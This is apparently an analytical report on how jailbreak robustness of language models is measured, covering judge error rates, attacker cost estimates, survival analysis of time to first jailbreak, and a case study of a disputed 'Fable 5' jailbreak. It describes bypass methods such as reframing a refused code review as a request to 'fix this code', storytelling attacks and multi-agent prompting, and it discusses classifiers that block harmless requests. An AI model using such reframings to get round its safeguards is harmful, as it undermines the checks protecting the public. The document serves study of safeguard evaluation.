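To check the automated judges, members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses. Where a label disagreed with the judges' verdict, reviewers labelled the response again without seeing the first label or the verdict. The judges agreed with the final labels 89.0 per cent of the time. They wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the responses that weren't jailbreaks and missed 23.6 per cent of those that were.

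The misses matter because an attack must succeed on 75 per cent of requests to count as universal. In biology, the judges missed 33 per cent of the real successes. At that rate across the whole test, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67 per cent on average, too low to count. The true effect could be larger or smaller, because most of the checked responses came from a sample balanced between successes and failures, and its error rates may not match those of the full test. Some biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 did reach 75 per cent. Even so, the absence of universal biology jailbreaks among the random attacks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems.

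The team also couldn't measure how often the judges miss jailbreaks on well-defended models, because after the second review it found no real jailbreaks among the 200 responses it had labelled from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Timm and colleagues argue that the judges' errors don't change the comparison between models. This seems right for the overall ranking, since missing a quarter of successes would hardly reduce hundreds of universal jailbreaks to none.

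### The average find and the first find

The average cost per find is the total spent on attacking a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. But a real attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop there. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost of the first find, for an attacker who works through the random attacks as follows:

1. Try an attack on eight requests and discard it if it succeeds on fewer than half.
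2. Test each survivor on 103 requests in total, and accept it if it succeeds on at least 75 per cent.
3. Stop at the first attack that passes.

The cost is then roughly

price per attempt × attempts per attack × attacks tried before one passes

Most of the saving comes from the cheap first step. An attacker who ran all 103 requests on every attack would pay $719 to $954 for a first find on Grok 4.5 and about $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, again excluding biology.

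The average cost per jailbreak differs from the cost of finding the first one partly because some jailbreaks are near-copies of each other. Suppose there are 100 tricks, each with ten wordings, and each wording costs $1 to test. A complete search costs $1,000, so if it finds ten jailbreaks, the average cost is $100 each. If all ten are wordings of one trick, an attacker who tests every wording of a trick before trying the next will spend about $500, on average, to find the first. If the ten belong to ten different tricks, the same attacker will spend about $87 on average.

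Timm and colleagues allow for this by raising the estimate when the successful attacks share many techniques. But they assume an attacker who tries the attacks in random order. In the example, that attacker would spend about $91 whether or not the jailbreaks were alike, so the correction may overstate the cost of finding the first one.

The two columns in the table also count different things. The average counts a jailbreak that is universal in any domain, while the first-find estimate is for an attacker who wants one in a particular domain, such as chemical weapons.

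Where the random search found nothing, the team used the rule of three to calculate a minimum average cost of $14,200. This minimum is the same for all twelve such combinations of model and domain, including biology on Grok 4.5, so it doesn't show which is hardest to break. A lucky attacker could also pay much less than the average. If the average were exactly $14,200, about one attacker in ten would succeed for under $1,500.

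### What hours and dollars add to a success rate

A success rate doesn't measure how much money or time each attempt takes. Suppose that 1 per cent of attempts succeed against each of two systems. If an attempt on the first is an automated message that costs a cent, a success costs about a dollar. If an attempt on the second takes an expert a day, a success takes about a hundred working days, and very few people could devote that much expert time to breaking it.

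Readers can compare the hours and dollars a jailbreak takes with the resources of different attackers. A cost of $102 will deter hardly anyone, while $14,200 might deter a curious hobbyist but not a government or a well-funded criminal group. Six hours of expert work is a serious obstacle for a novice who can't hire an expert, and UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its own staff.

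These figures can also include the work of finding the jailbreak. A success rate measured with a finished jailbreak shows how well it works for someone who already has it, but not how long it took to find.

Estimates of what a jailbreak costs in dollars depend on more than the safeguards. FAR.AI counts what the developer charges for each attempt and assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. If a developer halved its prices, the estimated cost would halve and the model really would be cheaper to attack, even though its safeguards hadn't changed.

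The time needed to find a jailbreak depends just as heavily on who does the work. The six-hour figure would be more informative if UK AISI gave ten similar experts the same access and reported how long each one took, including those who gave up. A developer could then estimate how many experts would break the system within a day or a month, which it can't do from a single discovery time or a success rate.

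## How soon after launch the first jailbreak is reported

UK AISI and FAR.AI measure robustness by the hours and dollars an attacker spends. Once a model is public, news reports more often give the time until somebody claims to have jailbroken it. Gülen (2025) wrote in *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* that a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator had broken nearly every major OpenAI release of the previous year and a half within hours or days of its launch.

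Time to first jailbreak is an appealing measure because outsiders can track it without the developer's help. But the people who announce jailbreaks decide for themselves what counts as one, and they rarely say how many attempts failed. Both problems affected the reports on GPT-5.

### The GPT-5 launch

At least three groups claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5 within a day of its release on 7 August 2025, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*, although an OpenAI spokesperson had described about 5,000 hours of red-teaming. OpenAI had trained the model with a new method, safe completion, which aims for the most helpful safe answer instead of a flat refusal.

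Most of those hours went into testing safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published a month later, describes more than 5,000 hours of this testing. The GPT-5 system card, quoted in CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025), gives a larger total of more than 9,000 hours by over 400 outside testers and experts, or about 22 hours per person. That total also covers work on violent attack planning, prompt injection and jailbreaks that work reliably. If 10,000 members of the public each spent an hour attacking GPT-5 on its first day, they would have spent more time on it than all these testers combined.

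The security company NeuralTrust published its claim on 8 August. *GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling* (Jordà, 2025) reports that a version called gpt-5-chat gave instructions for a Molotov cocktail. This was the only forbidden request in the GPT-5 test, and the paper reports one success, with the harmful part of the answer removed.

Tenable (2025), another security company, says it used four questions to get a full recipe for a Molotov cocktail within 24 hours of the release. Neither company's claim involved biological weapons.

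SPLX, which sells security testing for AI systems, used more than 1,000 attack scenarios to compare GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o in *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025). It tested the models under three conditions: no system prompt (the standing instructions that a business gives a model), a basic safety prompt, and a stronger prompt written by SPLX's own product. Higher scores are better.

| System prompt | GPT-5 security | GPT-5 safety | GPT-4o security | GPT-4o safety |
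|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 13.6 | 82.0 | 20.1 |
| Basic | 43.3 | 57.2 | 52.4 | 94.5 |
| SPLX's | 55.4 | 51.6 | 94.4 | 97.6 |

Press coverage focused on GPT-5's first row, but the GPT-4o figures cast some doubt on the test. GPT-4o's security score fell by 30 points when SPLX added basic safety instructions. If each of the four categories SPLX tested had about 250 scenarios, chance alone would rarely move a score by more than nine points. The security category includes access to sensitive data, so the system prompt may have given attackers something to steal, in which case the rows don't measure quite the same thing.

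The NeuralTrust and Tenable claims are consistent with the system card's results. According to SC Media, the card reported that GPT-5 did about as well as the older models GPT-4o and o3 on StrongReject, an academic test of jailbreak resistance. A model can do well on such a test and still fail against a company that keeps trying until one attempt succeeds.

SPLX's results come closer to a contradiction, because GPT-4o did much better than GPT-5 in most of its comparisons. But SPLX used different attacks and combined jailbreaks with other security problems in a single score. When CyberScoop asked OpenAI about the SPLX results, a spokesperson pointed to StrongReject, so each company was relying on a test it had chosen. The claims are harder to reconcile with Microsoft's launch-day announcement, reported by CyberScoop, that its own red team ranked GPT-5 among OpenAI's safest models.

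Testers had also broken GPT-5's safeguards before the public could try. The newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) reports that FAR.AI's team bypassed all the real-time safeguards and that OpenAI dealt with the vulnerability before release. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports on its biological safeguards, including those for GPT-5.

### Claims at other launches

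OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in the same week as GPT-5. Pliny announced a jailbreak of gpt-oss on X, with screenshots that appeared to show instructions for making methamphetamine, a Molotov cocktail, the nerve agent VX and malware. According to Gülen, Pliny used the same basic approach as on GPT-4o. OpenAI was running a $500,000 contest for reports of new risks in gpt-oss, but Pliny went public instead.

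AIM Intelligence, a security company in Seoul, said it had bypassed the safeguards of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, in 30 minutes and obtained detailed instructions for making sarin and smallpox virus. CIO Influence's *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes* repeats the company's announcement without an independent check. AIM says a change Anthropic made to help safety researchers made a nearly universal jailbreak possible. The change cut the model's refusals of questions about AI safety research from about 60 to 14 per cent, a drop that AIM says is reported in Anthropic's system card. The link between this change and the weapons instructions is AIM's own claim.

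In the table, an empty cell means that reliable information is missing. It doesn't mean that nobody jailbroke the model.

| Model and release | First public claim | Who made it | What they obtained | Layer defeated | Confirmation | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Within hours or days, by a later account | Pliny | | | | |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 48 hours | NeuralTrust | Molotov instructions | | | |
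| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Within hours | Pliny | Drug, weapon and malware instructions, in screenshots | Refusal training | | |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 1 day | NeuralTrust | Molotov instructions | Refusal training, apparently | Tenable reported the same outcome | Said it was continually improving safeguards |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | | AIM Intelligence | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 5 days | AIM Intelligence | Sarin and smallpox instructions, by its own account | | | |
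| Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | Within 3 days | Amazon researchers | Help that the safeguards normally block | | Anthropic called it potentially narrow | Said nobody had found a universal jailbreak |
| Grok 4.5, by July 2026 | 29 July 2026 | FAR.AI | Universal jailbreaks in several domains | Safeguards on the paid interface | | |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | In the system card | UK AISI | Universal jailbreaks for cyber requests | Refusals and classifiers, with grey-box access | OpenAI published the finding | Repairs between rounds |
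| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026 | | | | | | |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September 2026, limited access | | | | | | |

The Grok 4 claim comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *GPT-5 Safeguards Bypassed Using Storytelling-Driven Jailbreak*. AIM also said it had broken Gemini 3 Pro in under five minutes, but that is how long the attack took and doesn't show how soon after release it began.

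The entries for Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 come from systematic tests. Grok 4.5 was first jailbroken no later than the day FAR.AI published its leaderboard, and possibly earlier. UK AISI found its jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 before the model came out. Averaging these dates with Pliny's would therefore make little sense.

### Launches as survival data

Medical researchers use survival analysis to study the time from a fixed starting point, such as an operation, to a defined event, such as death. When some patients are still alive at the end of a study, the method uses the fact that they have lived at least that long. A model's release can serve as the starting point and its first jailbreak as the event, but both are hard to determine exactly.

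#### Starting the clock

Gülen's article must have the wrong release date for gpt-oss, because it gives 7 August but embeds Pliny's jailbreak post from 6 August. AIM's announcement gives the release date of Opus 4.6 as 6 February, while other records give 5 February, perhaps because of the time difference with Seoul. A one-day error matters a lot when a jailbreak is claimed to have taken 30 minutes, but hardly at all when it took a month.

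Staged releases make it harder to decide when launch happened. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reported on 3 September that the model would reach paying ChatGPT users and programmers using the API over the following week. The time to the first jailbreak could be counted from the announcement or from the day most customers got access. The later date seems better for comparing public attacks, because few people could have attacked the model before then.

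Calendar time also ignores the number of people attacking. If m people work separately and each finds jailbreaks at an average rate of λ per hour, the average wait for the first one is

1/(mλ)

If each attacker would need 500 hours on average to jailbreak a model, the first success comes after an average of half an hour with 1,000 attackers, but 50 hours with ten. A popular model will therefore tend to be jailbroken sooner than an obscure one with identical safeguards. Ideally, the time to the first jailbreak would be measured in total hours of attack, which the developer might be able to estimate from its logs.

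#### Stopping the clock

Claimants often report how soon they succeeded, but outsiders can check only the publication date. Tenable claims success within 24 hours, but its post is dated 11 August, four days after the release. AIM claims 30 minutes, but Intelligibberish's *Claude Opus 4.6 Jailbroken in 30 Minutes, Produced Bioweapon Instructions* (2026) dates the announcement to five days after the release. An analyst who trusts AIM's result but not its timing should record the time of the jailbreak as interval-censored, meaning that it is known only to fall within those five days.

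The time to the first jailbreak depends even more on what counts as one. If one forbidden answer is enough, GPT-5 was jailbroken a day after launch. OpenAI's biology bounty for the model was much stricter, requiring a universal jailbreak that got all ten questions answered without triggering moderation. None of the launch-week claims comes close to meeting that standard, and without published results, outsiders can't tell when, or whether, anyone has met it.

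The definition could also require confirmation. Franco (2026) tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of automated attempts, then had three separate judge models review every apparent success. Franco concluded that both models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". Three judge models are a better check than one screenshot, but they can all make the same mistakes. An even better check would be for another team to repeat the attack and have an expert assess the answers.

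A jailbreak found before launch should count only if it still works at launch. FAR.AI's bypass of GPT-5 shouldn't count, because OpenAI dealt with it before anyone could use it on the public product. If one of UK AISI's jailbreaks still worked on GPT-5.6 at launch, that model's survival time was zero, even if the public took weeks to find one.

#### Launches with no confirmed jailbreak

Leaving out the models that nobody has yet broken makes the remaining ones look typical. The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. At each time when a jailbreak occurs, the analyst counts the models still unbroken and under observation just before it, n, and the number that fall, d. The estimated share that survive past time t is the product of

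1 − d/n

over all the jailbreak times up to t.

For example, suppose an analyst follows six launches. Three models are jailbroken, on days 1, 2 and 10. The other three have no confirmed jailbreak when last checked, on days 5, 30 and 35. The estimated share of models not yet jailbroken drops to 5/6 on day 1 and 4/6 on day 2. The model last checked on day 5 then leaves the calculation, so the model jailbroken on day 10 is one of three remaining, and the estimate becomes 4/6 × 2/3, or 44 per cent. The median survival time is 10 days, because that is when the estimate first drops below half. An analyst who looked only at the three jailbroken models would have reported a median of 2 days.

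The method assumes that the models that drop out would have been jailbroken at the same rate as the rest. This may be wrong if people lose interest in a model because it is hard to break. The method also requires someone to have looked for claims up to a known date, so the rows for Astra, Opus 5.5 and Argon can't yet count as survivals. An empty cell could equally mean that a claim exists but nobody has recorded it.

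The analyst should also choose which launches to study before looking for jailbreaks. A sample drawn from articles about jailbreaks includes only models that someone claimed to have jailbroken, so it will contain very few robust ones.

### Biases in public claims

#### What people choose to publish

A company that tests five models and breaks one will probably write about that one. It may also try many forbidden requests and report the one that worked. Jordà says that NeuralTrust tested several objectives from earlier work by hand, but reports only the Molotov objective for GPT-5. Reporting one success is a reasonable way to show that a jailbreak is possible, but readers can't calculate a success rate from it.

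Security companies gain attention by quickly jailbreaking a famous model, and most of them sell a remedy. NeuralTrust's post recommends an AI gateway, which it sells, and ends with a link to book a demonstration. Tenable's post ends by recommending its own product, Tenable AI Exposure. SPLX says its prompt strengthening brings GPT-5 to "enterprise-grade safety levels", but in its own results GPT-5's overall score fell from 57 with the basic prompt to 55 with SPLX's. This doesn't make the jailbreaks false, and developers have a commercial interest in showing that their models resist jailbreaks, so it's unwise to rely on either side's choice of figures.

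Several reports of a jailbreak can also rest on a single claim. Trade publications repeated NeuralTrust's result within days, and the OECD's incident monitor recorded it in an AI-written entry, *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* (2025). All of these reports rely on Jordà's one observed success. Tenable's staff ran their own test, so their result does support the conclusion that GPT-5 could be prompted to give this particular answer.

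#### What outsiders can check

A screenshot may be edited, and even a genuine one doesn't show how many attempts failed, which settings the claimant used, or whether the instructions were correct. Language models often produce confident-sounding text about chemistry that wouldn't work in practice. More dangerous claims are harder to check because a responsible company would keep working instructions for sarin private, whereas it could publish most of a conversation about Molotov cocktails without doing much harm. AIM's claim is the most serious in the table and therefore one of the hardest to check.

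SecurityWeek calls Molotov instructions "a common test to prove a jailbreak". They work as a test because any reader can see that a model should refuse, and no specialist needs to judge the answer. But people can easily learn to make a Molotov cocktail without an AI model, so the jailbreak adds little to what they could already do.

#### Silent successes

People who jailbreak a model for their own use have no reason to announce it. Suppose ten people a day succeed and one in twenty publishes. On average, the first success then comes about 2.4 hours after launch and the first public claim after two days. An outsider who relied on public claims would overestimate the time to the first jailbreak about twentyfold.

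False claims push the figure the other way. Suppose nobody can break a model, but 1,000 people try, and each has a one in 500 chance of wrongly believing they have succeeded. The chance that at least one of them will have a false jailbreak to report is 86 per cent. We have no reason to expect these two errors to cancel, and they probably vary in size between launches. A famous model attracts more mistaken claims, whereas a model that criminals find especially useful may have more unreported jailbreaks.

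Developers sometimes publish unwelcome findings themselves. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 more susceptible to misuse in certain computer-use settings, and that in some cases the models knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. Anthropic published this in the same week as AIM's announcement. A record of only outsiders' jailbreaks would omit this finding, although Anthropic could examine far more of the evidence than a reader of AIM's press release could.

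### Early jailbreaks and severe misuse

A genuine jailbreak on the first day shows that an outsider with an ordinary account got past at least one layer of defence. Either testing before release missed the weakness, or the developer knew about it and accepted it. For harms that need only a single answer, this may be most of what a reader needs to know.

An early jailbreak report is much weaker evidence about projects that need many detailed answers on a closely guarded subject. GPT-5 gave instructions for making Molotov cocktails within a day of launch, but UK AISI found that by the end of its work with OpenAI, universal attacks on the biological safeguards required sophisticated techniques. Developing those attacks also triggered so many moderation flags that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user. A model can easily be weak in one area and strong in the other, since a developer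 will put more effort into blocking help with causing a pandemic than help with making Molotov cocktails.

The harm also depends on what the model can do. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the larger model to be as dangerous as OpenAI could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that it still didn't reach the company's high-risk threshold. If that is right, Pliny's jailbreak removed refusals from a model that couldn't provide the most dangerous help. Someone who doubts OpenAI's conclusion would need to test the model's abilities directly, because the speed of the jailbreak has no bearing on them.

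If true, AIM's claim about Opus 4.6 would be far more serious than the others. The 30 minutes matter less than whether the instructions for sarin and smallpox were accurate and detailed enough to use. Specialists could check them privately, but there appears to be no public record that anyone has.

Launch-week headlines can also draw attention to the wrong models. FAR.AI found dozens of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 by combining techniques at random, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that a person could find some of the building blocks in about fifteen minutes with a simple search. This is much stronger evidence of a risk of severe misuse than a single Molotov recipe, but FAR.AI made no claim about how soon after launch the model was first jailbroken.

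For severe misuse, a better measure would be the time from when ordinary customers get the complete product until an independent assessor confirms a universal jailbreak in a high-risk domain. It would count only jailbreaks created by someone the developer could have banned while they were working on it. No developer appears to publish this figure for any of its models.

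## The Fable 5 case, June and July 2026

In June 2026, a jailbreak report in launch week led the US government to impose export controls on Claude Fable 5, and customers lost access to the model for almost three weeks. Such reports usually lead only to some bad press and a repair. There were two claims at the time, and they are easy to confuse. Pliny, who had announced jailbreaks of several OpenAI models, claimed to have broken Fable 5 as well, and researchers at Amazon privately reported a way round its cybersecurity safeguards. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote that the model's restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days", which could describe either claim.

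### The statement at launch

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of vetted partners for defensive security work. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Someone who triggers the classifiers can therefore still get any help that Opus 4.8 would give.

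In its launch post, Anthropic reported that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. It defined a universal jailbreak as any prompt, script or harness that lets a user interact with the model as if it had no safeguards. Outside red-teaming organisations hadn't found one for long tasks either, but UK AISI had "made progress towards one" in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely.

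SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* adds that the bounty participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks that each worked on a specific task. Participants spent about a third as many hours on this bounty as on Anthropic's first, so the upper bound on universal jailbreaks is looser, at three per 1,000 hours. The estimate for task-specific jailbreaks is one per 500 hours. If 10,000 people as skilled as the participants each spent an hour attacking Fable 5 in its first days, they would find about 20 task-specific jailbreaks, and the upper bound would allow up to 30 universal ones.

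Anthropic had also tested Fable 5 with automated attackers, which had 400 turns to complete a short offensive task and could go back and try again whenever the classifiers blocked them. They succeeded 5.4 per cent of the time, compared with 56.6 per cent against Opus 4.8. Anthropic says these tasks were mostly simple and that it had seen no successful jailbreaks on more realistic ones.

Anthropic had good evidence that Fable 5 was harder to jailbreak than its earlier public models, and equally good evidence that narrow jailbreaks existed. In the launch post, Anthropic claimed only that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak.

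### Pliny's claim

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny announced the jailbreak on X shortly after the release and said it used multi-agent prompting. Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what was supposedly Fable 5's system prompt.

If one method had extracted dangerous help on all those subjects, it would have come close to a universal jailbreak and contradicted what Anthropic said at launch. Anthropic denied that Pliny had jailbroken the safety systems. It said that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs, that the rest contained only general information already in public sources, and that Pliny had only bypassed the model's conversational refusals while the classifiers kept running.

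The first point is plausible, because Opus 4.8 takes over when the classifiers are triggered, and a screenshot may not show which model wrote the answer. The point about the classifiers explains less than it seems to, because if they were running and the text still reached Pliny, they either classified it as harmless or missed it. The dispute therefore depends on what the text contained. An outside expert would need the complete answers to settle that, and SecurityWeek's article doesn't mention any independent assessment.

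Anthropic also said that a wider review of recent usage had found nobody getting dangerous content past the safeguards. This is weaker evidence if the review relied on tools similar to the classifiers, because it would tend to miss the same things the classifiers miss. The system prompt matters least, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts. The public evidence is not enough to show that Pliny had a universal jailbreak, though it doesn't rule one out.

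### From Amazon's report to the directive

The Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, read their report at Anthropic's request. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues. When the researchers asked it to fix the code instead, it did, and they took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the fixes. The model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses, as *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) points out.

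Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about the report. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. According to one official, the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

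A letter imposing export controls arrived at about 5.20 p.m. ITWeb Brainstorm's *Fix this code* (2026) reports that it came from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, amid fears that military intelligence services in countries such as Russia or China could use the models. The controls covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone, and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

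The government restored some US organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak. Three weeks had passed since launch, but the public had been able to attack the model for only about three and a half days. If those three weeks are counted as survival time, the public had access for about a sixth of it, though expert testing continued during the suspension.

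### What the parties argued

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the flaws in the demonstration the company had reviewed as few, minor and already known. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, developers would have to stop releasing frontier models. Anthropic's own testing supports this argument, since the bounty had found two narrow jailbreaks before launch and that standard would have prevented Fable 5's release.

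The government's case is harder to assess, because it comes mostly from unnamed officials and Anthropic says the letter gave no specifics about the concern. An official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar set by Mythos. Another source said Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* says David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix the issue and return Fable 5 to general release.

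The report was arguably worth taking seriously even if its results were minor, because a safeguard that fails against a slightly different request within three days may fail elsewhere too. This one protected what Anthropic called the strongest hacking model available. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* similarly describes the government's concern as offensive capabilities reaching the wrong hands. These concerns justify a quick investigation, but they don't show that the model was dangerous enough to withdraw.

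Politics may also have played a part. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's decision to consult her may have inflamed tensions. The Register had asked the administration for comment but had not received a reply when it reported on Moussouris's account in *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt* (Lyons, 2026).

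An Amazon spokesperson told Axios that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Kahn notes that outsiders didn't know why Amazon had decided to test Fable 5 or when it first contacted Anthropic. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it stood to lose from the shutdown.

Moussouris argued that the technique wasn't a bypass, because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day. She also said nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defence. She says Anthropic isn't paying her, according to a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026). But Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, and she had spent years arguing against broad export controls on security tools. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the directive. According to Moussouris, the other signatories hadn't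 read the Amazon report, so their letter is better evidence of how defenders use these models than of what the researchers found.

She and the government disagree about which of Fable 5's two responses was the mistake. If the model was right to refuse the security review, it should also have refused an indirect request for the same information, and Amazon had found a jailbreak. If the review was harmless, the model was wrong to refuse it, and the researchers had merely found a way around an unnecessary refusal. Anthropic takes a position between these, accepting that the technique bypassed a safeguard but saying that the safeguard was blocking something Anthropic didn't consider dangerous.

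### Why Anthropic blocks harmless requests

Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards follow the design of the final system in Anthropic's bounties, in which a probe passes suspicious traffic to a second classifier. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic weighted the training examples towards long tasks because it thinks those enable widespread abuse. On ExploitBench, with nobody trying to evade them, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 sessions, after an average of 27 turns.

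These classifiers also block a band of probably harmless requests, called the safety margin, which affects how many jailbreaks people report. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it looks. A request to build a chain of exploits scores 90, a request to look for flaws in a program scores 50, and ordinary debugging scores 20. An attacker can disguise any request so that it scores 25 points lower.

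If the classifier blocks everything scoring 70 or higher, the disguised exploit request scores 65 and gets through. Lowering the threshold to 40 blocks that request, but it also blocks the undisguised request to search for flaws. Disguising the search request lowers its score to 25, so it gets through. The lower threshold therefore prevents a serious jailbreak but creates a minor one, since the higher threshold already allowed the search without a jailbreak. A developer that widens its safety margin should expect more reports of minor jailbreaks, even though its model is safer.

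Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than for any earlier model. After the model returned, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block, which makes it possible to see where each part of the Amazon finding belongs:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 | Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block | None reported |
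| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block | Code showing how to exploit one flaw |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin | The flaws it identified |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow | The fixes |

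Most of the finding belongs in the bottom two rows, as Anthropic maintains, but the exploit code is harder to place there. Anthropic didn't mention this code in its statement of 12 June. On 30 June it acknowledged that Fable 5 had produced exploit code in one case, though it described the finding as involving only routine defensive work. Yet Anthropic lists exploit development as a high-risk activity, and it says elsewhere in the same post that it blocks automatic exploit generation. A script that checks whether a fix works may have to trigger the original flaw, so the line between a test and an exploit isn't always clear. Even so, this output seems to fall into a category that Anthropic meant to block.

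### What weaker models could do

Anthropic's main defence was that other models could do the same things. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws in the Amazon report. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

If this is right, an attacker gained nothing from these outputs, because another model could have found the same flaws. Opus 4.8 was already handling many of the requests that Fable 5's classifiers rejected. The government was worried about Mythos-level hacking, and the comparison is good evidence that the Amazon researchers hadn't demonstrated any.

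This result is weaker evidence about what the technique could do on harder problems. If a strong pupil and a weak pupil get equal marks on an easy test, that doesn't show they're equally good at mathematics. The researchers used known flaws and flaws they had planted themselves. Fable 5 might have found only easy flaws because the safeguards held back its full ability, or because the code contained only easy flaws.

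A better test would use the technique on problems where Mythos 5 does much better than Opus 4.8. One of Anthropic's internal evaluations asks models to find flaws at about 830 entry points in open-source software, without any clues. Mythos 5 produced at least a crash caused by a memory error on 80.0 per cent of them, and Opus 4.8 on 61.5 per cent. Testers could run Fable 5 on the same software using the Amazon technique. A score near 62 per cent would suggest that the technique gave no access to Mythos 5's extra ability, while a score near 80 would suggest nearly full access. With 830 trials, chance would usually move the score by only three or four points, so the result would be fairly clear. Anthropic's account of the episode doesn't describe such a test.

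### The repair and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique and says the classifier blocks it in over 99 per cent of cases. The company says that in the remaining cases the model may provide information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

The figure helps show whether people can copy what Amazon did, which mattered once the press had described it. But like OpenAI's score of zero on its repaired CyberGym attack, it doesn't measure how well the model resists other ways of asking for the same thing. The outside partner's test before launch had a similar limitation. Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message cyber requests in that test, even when the partner applied 30 public jailbreak techniques, but Amazon's researchers got further with an ordinary request that most people wouldn't consider a jailbreak technique.

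The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic doesn't say how many more. Even a small increase could affect many people, because honest programmers greatly outnumber attackers. Suppose one coding request in 10,000 is malicious, and the classifier flags every malicious request but also one harmless request in 100. It would then flag about 100 harmless requests for every malicious one.

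Moussouris had predicted this problem in June. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she points out that coding and debugging are defenders' daily work, and that a defender who triggers the classifier gets a weaker model. Attackers can meanwhile use foreign models or models with fewer restrictions. Her argument is strongest for easy flaws, which many models can find, and weaker for flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, because attackers have no ready substitute for such a model.

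Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's good opinion of the old safeguards is notable because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose head had signed the directive. But Anthropic is reporting a favourable verdict on its own product, and it doesn't say how many hours CAISI spent testing, what level of access it had or how many jailbreaks it found, so the verdict can't be compared with UK AISI's results on other models.

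### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

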